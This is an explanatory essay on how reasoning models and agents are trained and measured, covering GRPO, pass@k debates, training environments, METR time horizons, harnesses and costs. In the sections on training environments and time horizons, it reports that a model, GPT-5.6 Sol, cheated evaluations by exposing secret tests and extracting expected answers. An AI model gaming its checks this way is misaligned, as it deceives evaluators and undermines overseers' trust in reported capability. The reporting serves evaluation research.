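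Followers also make their own discoveries. DeepSeek's V3 was the best open pre-trained model of its time and used a tenth of the compute of its nearest open rival, Llama 3. Epoch AI attributes this to three changes in the model's design. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025. Yet each spent more of it on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if the leaders' outputs were enough to build their models.

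Ho guesses that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the followers' compute has grown roughly in step with the leaders'. A frontier model that outsiders couldn't query would help separate these explanations. If followers took much longer than usual to match it, copied outputs would probably be the main reason for the short lag. If they took about as long as before, shared methods and the followers' compute would be the better explanation.

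## Reasoning, reinforcement learning and longer thinking

R1-Zero learned to reason by attempting problems. A program checked its answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model doesn't need a stronger one to learn from, so the leading developer can use the method too. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or mainly makes existing ones more reliable.

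### One training step

DeepSeek used a method named group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). With the settings in *DeepSeek-R1*, one step goes like this:

1. The developer picks 32 questions with checkable answers.
2. The model writes 16 answers to each question.
3. A program marks every answer. It compares the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code on test cases. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
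4. The method compares each reward with the average for the same question.
5. The training update makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. A cap limits how strongly the update can respond to any one token.

The comparison in the fourth part gives each answer a number, its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

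If the model writes eight answers and two are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six of the eight were correct, each correct answer would get only +0.58. Correct answers therefore affect training most when they are rare. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even those in a false start that the model later corrected.

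If all eight answers are wrong or all eight are correct, each score equals the average, so every advantage is 0. The model then learns nothing from the question, however much compute was used to answer it. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) drop both kinds of question from the update and permanently stop using questions that the model solves at least 90 percent of the time.

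If a model solves a problem on a fraction p of its attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^16. This chance is 15 percent if p is 1 percent, but only 1.6 percent if p is 0.1 percent. With 500 attempts, a model with the lower success rate has a 39 percent chance. *BroRL* (2025) proposes using far more attempts per question for a similar reason. In its simulations, large groups of attempts also prevented updates from making known correct answers less likely.

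The effect of reinforcement learning depends heavily on the starting model. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), models with 3 billion parameters failed to reason about cause and effect both before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In models with 7 billion or more, RLVR generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning on two of the three kinds of question.

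The method of checking answers also matters. DeepSeek chose not to use another neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. Answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check reliably, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that the recent speed-up it measured may not extend to work that is harder to check.

### Thinking for longer

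Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. It can go toward one long chain of reasoning or many separate attempts. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first prominent model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, o1 would place among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME mathematics competition and in the 89th percentile in competitive programming.

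OpenAI published two charts showing that o1's AIME accuracy rose with training compute and with test-time compute, both plotted on a logarithmic scale. Where such a curve is straight, every doubling of compute adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens then helps as much as going from 16,000 to 32,000, although the second step adds 16 times as many tokens.

R1-Zero shows how training and longer thinking work together. Its AIME score rose during training from 15.6 percent to the 77.9 percent reported earlier. Its answers also grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek rewarded only correctness and a required format. The model began to check its work and try other approaches. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both the scores and the length of the answers jumped. Some of the gain therefore came from learning to use more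 tokens, which makes every answer more expensive.

Making many separate attempts also has limits. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult original mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 46 percent of the problems at least once in 32 runs, but only one of those had not been solved in any other run in the study. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model did, which Epoch AI attributes to its being the only model that could search the web. On that explanation, web search added more newly solved problems than repeated attempts with GPT-5 did.

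### Would more pre-training have done as well?

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 percent of the pre-training compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. If DeepSeek had spent that compute on more pre-training instead, loss would have fallen by about 0.2 percent, based on the scaling law for text with an exponent of 0.05. It's hard to see how such a small change could have raised the AIME score by 62 points, as reinforcement learning did.

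Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates that GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, would have needed on the order of ten times as much pre-training to match o1 on GPQA, MATH and a set of mock AIME problems. Ho and Berg suggest that about half of the benefit comes from the reasoning training and half from thinking at length. Even with their thinking switched off, reasoning models do better than the models they started from.

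If the tenfold figure also held for R1-Zero, DeepSeek would have needed extra pre-training compute equal to nine times its original run to match the gain from reinforcement learning. That is 240 times the compute the reinforcement learning used. The comparison is rough because it uses a figure from a different company's model, assumes that scores would have kept rising with pre-training as before, and leaves out the extra tokens in every answer. But the gap is wide enough that these errors are unlikely to change which method needs less compute for a first run of this size.

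Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher model, so even the developer with the largest budget benefits from it. It therefore raised frontier capability, at least on problems with checkable answers.

### What a thousand examples can do

In early 2025, two projects trained existing models to reason at length using very little data. *s1* (2025) selected 1,000 training questions from an initial 59,000, and *LIMO* (2025) used fewer than 1,000. Both trained the models to imitate worked solutions, without reinforcement learning.

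Training on a thousand solutions probably teaches a model how to use what it learned in pre-training, by writing out the steps, checking them and starting again when something is wrong. A thousand solutions are too few to teach it much new mathematics. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) supports this, finding that base models, which have had only pre-training, could already carry out individual reasoning actions of this kind.

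But a small dataset can depend on a lot of earlier work. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) describes the models used in the *s1* approach as distilled from o1-like systems. As with other distillation, the stronger model had to exist first, and somebody also had to choose a thousand good questions from a much larger pool. These results therefore mostly make an existing ability to reason at length more widely available.

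Wu also doubts that such models reproduce o1's gains from longer thinking. The *s1* approach controls length by cutting the reasoning short or by adding the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop. Most of the rise in scores with longer thinking came from cutting, because short limits lowered the scores and looser limits let them return to their level without a limit. By contrast, models trained with reinforcement learning exceeded their earlier best scores as they learned to think for longer.

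Reinforcement learning can also add to what a small model has learned by imitation. The *Empirical Study* applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained on distilled data, and the model then scored 39.3 percent on AIME. DeepSeek's student model of that size, which had learned only by imitation, scored 28.9 percent.

### New ability or greater reliability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models before and after reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model can improve on pass@1 and still get worse at large k, as in this invented example with two problems:

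| | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, in some cases by nearly 30 points, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In one of the team's own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

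They concluded that this training finds solutions the base model could already produce and makes them more likely. On AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems. By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student did better than its own base model at every number of attempts, because it had learned reasoning patterns from its teacher.

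One objection is that pass@k in mathematics counts lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct, and concludes that the training does promote correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues had checked for guessing by hand. Of the 25 hardest school-level problems their base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning, so guessing can't explain much of their result on such problems. In programming, passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

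A better objection is that a falling total can hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed on all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during standard training, while the model stopped solving other problems that had been solvable. With updates limited to the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. However, 256 failures don't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row 77 percent of the time, so some of the apparent gains could be luck, though chance alone wouldn't explain the rise in overall pass@256.

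Longer training may help too. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training could eventually give a model abilities that its base model lacks. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Its developers reported that the trained model used solution strategies the base model lacked, and it rivalled larger models on some benchmarks.

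Other work mostly supports the view that the training improves reliability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each problem at least once in 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5 percent per attempt. Short training mainly taught the model to format its answers, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internal workings of models doing arithmetic and found that training changed what they wrote but not how they represented reasoning errors.

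*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a plausible account of how the losses happen. In its theoretical model, a problem has a common wrong approach and a rare correct one. If the correct approach doesn't turn up in the first few groups of attempts, other updates can settle the language model on the wrong one. Problems that the base model solves only occasionally are most at risk. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that some trained models varied their wording more than before but converged on fewer final answers.

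Experiments with artificial problems help to show the limit of what reinforcement learning can add. *Select and Improve* (2026) first taught models to reason forwards, backwards or both ways, using problems of two to five steps. The models were about 80 percent accurate on these, and reinforcement learning extended that accuracy to problems of six to nine steps. But it did not teach the forward-only models to reason backwards or the backward-only models to reason forwards, and their overall accuracy levelled off at 60 and 50 percent respectively. The model taught both strategies improved further because it learned which one to choose.

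On this evidence, ordinary training runs mostly make models more reliable. Models do find new solutions with longer training or harder problems, but the controlled experiments show few signs that they invent strategies from nothing.

### Why reliability can move the frontier

Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and one wrong step ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time solves the whole problem in 0.5 percent of its attempts (0.9^50). At 99 percent per step, it succeeds in 61 percent. On a 200-step problem, the same improvement raises the success rate from less than one in a billion to 13 percent. A model can therefore start solving problems it would practically never have solved before, without learning any new kind of step.

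*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this the multiplicative barrier and argues that it reconciles the two sides. Practice on solvable problems makes each step more reliable, so some attempts at longer problems begin to succeed. Those problems then become useful for training too.

In practice, models don't combine steps so easily. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills until they often scored above 69 percent on each. Almost all of them still failed when a problem needed two of the skills together, and accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

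Training on combined problems can help models solve longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems, joined so that the answer to one became an input to the other, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69 percent, compared with 40 percent after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78 and 58 percent. The test chains were only one problem longer than those in training, so the results don't show whether the benefit would extend to hundreds of steps.

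Pass@k also gives the base model help it wouldn't have in real use. Someone has to recognise the one correct answer among 128, which is easy with an answer key but often hard on a new problem. Yue and colleagues say they use the measure to find the limits of a model's ability, not its practical value. The frontier is what a system can do in practice, so raising a success rate from 1 to 60 percent can advance it even if the base model had the ability in some sense.

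There is plenty of room for gains of this kind. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and all of the trained models scored more than 40 points lower with one attempt per problem than the base model did with 256.

### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how returns to reinforcement learning change as compute grows. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems solved:

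score = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R is the starting score. A is the ceiling, the score the run would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A method that lowers M saves compute without changing the ceiling, A. If B = 1 and a new method halves M, a small developer whose compute equalled the old M goes from half of the possible gain to two thirds, while a large developer with 16 times as much compute goes from 94 to 97 percent. Raising A helps the large developer more and allows scores that the old method could not reach with any amount of compute.

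Most of their experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and measured success on mathematics problems held out from the training collection.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Writing new answers while the model trains, with less idle time | Reaches about the same ceiling sooner |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Raises the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Longer answers (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher ceiling, slower start |
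| More questions in each step | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger starting model | Much higher ceiling |

Longer answers and larger steps look worse in a short run and better in a long one, so small tests can mislead here too. To address this, Khatri and colleagues fit a curve to early results and extend it. For their longest run, they used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict scores over the next 50,000, and the actual scores stayed close.

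Ceiling and speed are harder to separate than the formula implies. When the researchers removed one component at a time from their finished recipe, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed. More precise arithmetic had raised the ceiling of a simpler recipe, but it made little difference to the smaller model in the finished one. It corrects small mismatches between the software that writes the answers and the software that trains on them, so the lower ceiling without it was partly an engineering fault. Three identical runs also differed by about 0.02.

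The effect of model size is the most relevant to the frontier. A mixture-of-experts model from Meta's Llama 4 family passed the smaller model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its ceiling was much higher. Pre-training therefore remains necessary, because a stronger starting model gains more from reinforcement learning. This favours developers who can afford both.

### How much can one attempt teach?

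In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently. A model gets feedback on every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that this lowers the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

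Information theory gives the most that a right-or-wrong verdict can convey when the model succeeds with probability p:

bits = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward provides an average of one bit of information per answer when the model's chance of success is p = 0.5, and 0.08 bits when p = 0.01. One bit is the maximum whether the answer takes 10,000 tokens or a million, so the reward provides less information per token as developers train models for longer tasks.

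In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from the benchmark results of OpenAI's reasoning models that matching the gain from 100 times more test-time compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Developers could make large increases at first because they started from so little. Khatri and colleagues put the increase from o1 to o3 at more than tenfold. But R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75 percent as much compute as its pre-training. From that level, a 27-fold increase would bring reinforcement learning up to the compute used for pre-training, and a 10,000-fold increase would take it to 375 times that amount. Ord expects most further gains from this approach to need ever longer answers.

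Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes two replies to Ord. The first is that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly, but this concerns capabilities that already exist and leaves open what the next advance will cost. The second is that data on how reinforcement learning scales are limited, so the ratio of 10,000 to 100 is very uncertain. This reply is harder for Ord to answer, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use for this training.

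Counting bits also doesn't measure how useful they are. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, each marked right or wrong, so it received at most 5.3 million bits, or less than 0.7 megabytes. Its AIME score rose fivefold. So little information could have such a large effect only if pre-training had already supplied most of what the model needed. This fits the results with a thousand examples and suggests that returns could fall once a model uses its existing abilities well, unless better pre-training adds to them.

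### Mathematics in late 2026

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems that can take experts weeks. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5 percent. GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

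The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected set, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after addressing errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 now has 43 problems. Errors can't account for most of the rise, because even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the first score would have been only about 9 percent on the remaining problems.

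OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used before the correction. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept private, so there was no sign that OpenAI's access had raised the score. That check doesn't cover Astra. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the progress since 2025 came from reinforcement learning, because the models differ in pre-training, tools and thinking time as well.

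Unsolved problems remain much harder. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tests AI systems on 68 open questions from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per question for each system. A solution must be a formal proof or disproof that the program Lean can verify, so answers can be checked reliably. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent. On most of the others, every attempt would earn zero at the start of training, so a model trained with GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

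## Agents, training environments and long tasks

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a booking system. It chooses an action, reads the result and repeats this until it signals that the task is finished. Developers train agents with the same kind of reinforcement learning they use for mathematics, but each attempt takes place in a simulated workplace called an environment.

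### Inside a training environment

Take a software repository with a known bug. The developer packages the code with everything needed to run it, describes the bug and holds back a set of tests. One attempt then goes like this:

1. The model receives the description and a list of tools.
2. It calls a tool, for example to search the code, and the environment returns the output.
3. It reads files, edits them and runs the program, often over dozens of calls.
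4. When the model submits its work or runs out of time, a program runs the hidden tests, and the result sets the reward.

The developer can also save the successful attempts and train another model to imitate them.

The tasks must be hard enough that some attempts fail and easy enough that others succeed. They also need variety, since practice at fixing Python code may not help an agent cancel a flight. And the check must be hard to cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed one task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer. If a training environment rewarded such attempts, training would make them more common.

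Building such tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Someone has to write the software, solve the task to prove that it's possible, and look for ways to pass the check without solving the task. If a task takes an expert a week, the trial solution alone may take a week of an expert's time. METR does similar work when it builds tests. In a January 2026 post on the limitations of time horizons, one of its researchers called both constructing the tasks and timing people on them "super expensive".

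Companies such as Surge AI and Mercor recruit programmers, doctors and lawyers to write tasks and grading criteria. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

### Experiments with agent data

Moonshot AI's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes how to produce tool-use data without building a real environment for every task. The company collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated descriptions of over 20,000 more. Language models played the users and simulated the tools' responses. Another model graded each attempt against the task's criteria, and only successful attempts went into the training data. For programming tasks, Moonshot ran the code instead of simulating the results.

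Kimi K2 solved 65.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in single attempts. That was a strong result for an open model that didn't reason at length. It was close to but below the best systems, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which was released that May and scored about 72 percent. Kimi K2's score reflects the whole model, so it doesn't show how much the tool-use data contributed.

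SWE-smith, a 2025 project by John Yang and colleagues, makes software tasks by automatically adding bugs to working Python code. It keeps the bugs that make an existing test fail, and that test then checks whether a model has fixed the bug. The researchers created 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it solved 40.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified. This was a record for open models, but Anthropic had reported 62 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself. Like other distillation, training on Claude's attempts made part of an existing ability cheaper.

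LIMI (2025) used 78 examples, each a record of people working with an AI agent on software or research. Training on them raised the open model GLM-4.5's score from 45.1 to 73.5 percent on AgencyBench, a test from the same research group. Training on 10,000 examples from another dataset raised it to just 47.8 percent. The 78 examples resembled the test tasks, and GLM-4.5 had already learned to use tools, so the result mostly shows how well a few good examples can bring out an existing ability. The trained model easily beat the other open models in the main comparison, but this doesn't establish a lead over the best closed systems.

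DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model has better evidence on the variety of training environments. The company generated 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks that were hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning a trip under many constraints. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone raised scores on separate tool-use tests, while training only on programming and web search did not. V3.2 narrowed the gap with the best closed models on agent tests but still scored below them.

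All four projects came from developers behind the frontier. DeepSeek's result is the most useful for judging what a frontier developer could gain, because its model learned from its own attempts and didn't need a stronger agent to copy.

### Reliability over many steps

As with long mathematics problems, small gains in reliability compound over an agent's many steps. On a 50-step task, raising the success rate per step from 98 to 99.5 percent raises the chance of finishing without a mistake from about 36 to 78 percent. Making a quarter as many mistakes also lets the agent handle tasks four times as long, since the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 34 steps to 138.

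An agent can get the same improvement by repairing its mistakes. If it errs on 2 percent of steps but fixes three quarters of those errors, only 0.5 percent of its steps leave a lasting error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to improvements in reliability, adapting to mistakes, reasoning and tool use.

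Real failures are less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always fails at another third. Its failures therefore depend heavily on the task, and another attempt often won't help.

The same pattern appears in METR's estimates at different success rates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes. If every step carried the same risk, the 80 percent horizon would be nearly four hours. METR (2026) found in March that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve could double the 80 percent figure, but that would still be well below four hours. The model evidently fails some fairly short tasks for reasons other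 than the number of steps.

### How time horizons have grown

METR fits this curve to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded figures for how long a programmer would take to do the tasks each model could do: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). These gains raised frontier capability, since each model went well beyond what earlier systems could do. The figures don't show how much agent training contributed, because pre-training, reasoning and computation per task also changed.

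The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old set. Part of the apparent speed-up came from revised estimates for models it had already measured. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent.

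Horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, lowers its estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. A few machine-learning tasks account for most of that difference, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty.

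The doubling time is more robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and for people's failed attempts. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, whose faster times would make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time too.

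A steady doubling of time horizons also doesn't mean that ability is improving steadily. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was in this easier range, but the later growth was not.

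Cheating has made the newest readings even harder to interpret. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost entirely on how it scores the attempts in which the model exploited the test:

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

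METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its usual software, though the wording of instructions can also affect that rate.

### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, so developers can build similar training environments. According to the January post on limitations, a test would have to be more realistic than the environments AI companies train on to avoid overestimating real-world performance. Horizons for mathematics are similar to those on METR's tasks, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter.

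In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results as evidence of rapid progress that is getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that growth remained exponential for some abilities but that models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. Models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Work that requires judgement is hard to check, which limits reinforcement learning.

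In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR-based projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work, and that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, and internal work differs from METR's tasks in many ways. It doesn't show that METR's trend is wrong for the tasks METR uses, but it is good reason to doubt that a doubling on those tasks means a doubling in the length of work a company can hand over to agents.

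### The software around the model

The harness is the software that passes information between a model and its environment. It determines which tools the model has and what information the model can retain. Changing the harness can raise a model's score without further training.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories into summaries.

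Astra's best score was 62.7 percent on the standard harness and 99.9 percent on the adapter. With maximum reasoning effort on both, the adapter raised the score from 62.7 to 98.6 percent and cut the cost by a third, from $26,098 to $17,332. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra reached 96.7 percent on the adapter.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the output tokens. The standard harness deleted the private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI trains its models with that reasoning retained, which helps explain why they did badly without it.

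TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a large improvement in the model. The adapter used for the 99.9 percent score accounts for the other 37 points.

Harnesses don't always matter this much. METR found no difference when it replaced its own simpler software with the programming tools Claude Code and Codex, according to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. The effect on ARC-AGI-3 is probably large because the games depend so much on remembering earlier discoveries. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much real work.

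### Does the cost grow faster than the task?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord asked whether longer horizons partly reflect higher spending on each task. He proposed measuring an agent's hourly cost, which is the price of an attempt at a task divided by the hours a person would need to do it. If an agent's horizon and the cost of each attempt both triple, its hourly cost stays the same. If the cost rises faster than the horizon, the agent becomes less competitive with people even as it handles longer tasks.

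Ord read the costs from a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. At their cheapest points, the agents ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Costs rose steeply near each model's limit:

| Model | Cheaper point | Near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour | $13 an hour |
| GPT-5 | $13 an hour (45-minute tasks) | $120 an hour (2-hour tasks) |
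| o3 | $40 an hour | $350 an hour (1.5-hour tasks) |

An attempt by GPT-5 at a 45-minute task cost about $10. An attempt at a two-hour task cost about $240, or about 24 times as much for a task less than three times as long. The agent still failed about half the time.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but the chart covered few models, and the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models may have been several times too high. He also compared cost with time horizon rather than release date, so he didn't measure how hourly costs changed over time.

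A simple calculation shows why reliability matters so much for cost. Assume that every hour of a task carries the same risk of failure, that the agent starts again after each failure, and that someone can recognise success for free. The chance of finishing a task of length t is then (1/2)^(t/h), so the agent needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average. If each attempt costs c per human-hour of work,

cost per completed human-hour = c × 2^(t/h)

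If an agent has a two-hour horizon and its attempts cost $12 an hour, its completed work costs $24 an hour on two-hour tasks and $192 an hour on eight-hour tasks. It is cheaper than a $120-an-hour engineer on tasks of up to about 6.6 hours. Halving the price of each attempt extends that limit to 8.6 hours and doubling the horizon extends it to 13.3, so on long tasks a more reliable agent helps more than cheaper attempts. The agent would do better than this if it saved its progress, and worse on a task it always fails.

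The ARC-AGI-3 results from 2026 show that better performance doesn't have to cost more. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 percent at a cost of $49,791 with no reasoning effort, and 62.7 percent at a cost of $26,098 with maximum effort. The adapter lowered costs further. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on games, though, and the results don't show how the hourly cost of long software tasks has changed from one generation of models to the next.

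If Ord is right, an agent may first complete a task at a price few people would pay, and wider use would have to wait for the price to fall.

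## The falling cost of running a model

The price of a given level of ability falls quickly. Some of the reduction comes from running the same model more efficiently, which leaves its abilities unchanged. Some comes from switching to a cheaper model that does almost as well, and some from sellers accepting less profit. Only part of the reduction helps a developer build a better system.

### Running the same model for less

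To generate one token, a chip reads the model's parameters from memory and does a little arithmetic with each. Reading them usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore process many users' requests together, in a batch, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each user. Batching doesn't change the answers, although each user may wait slightly longer.

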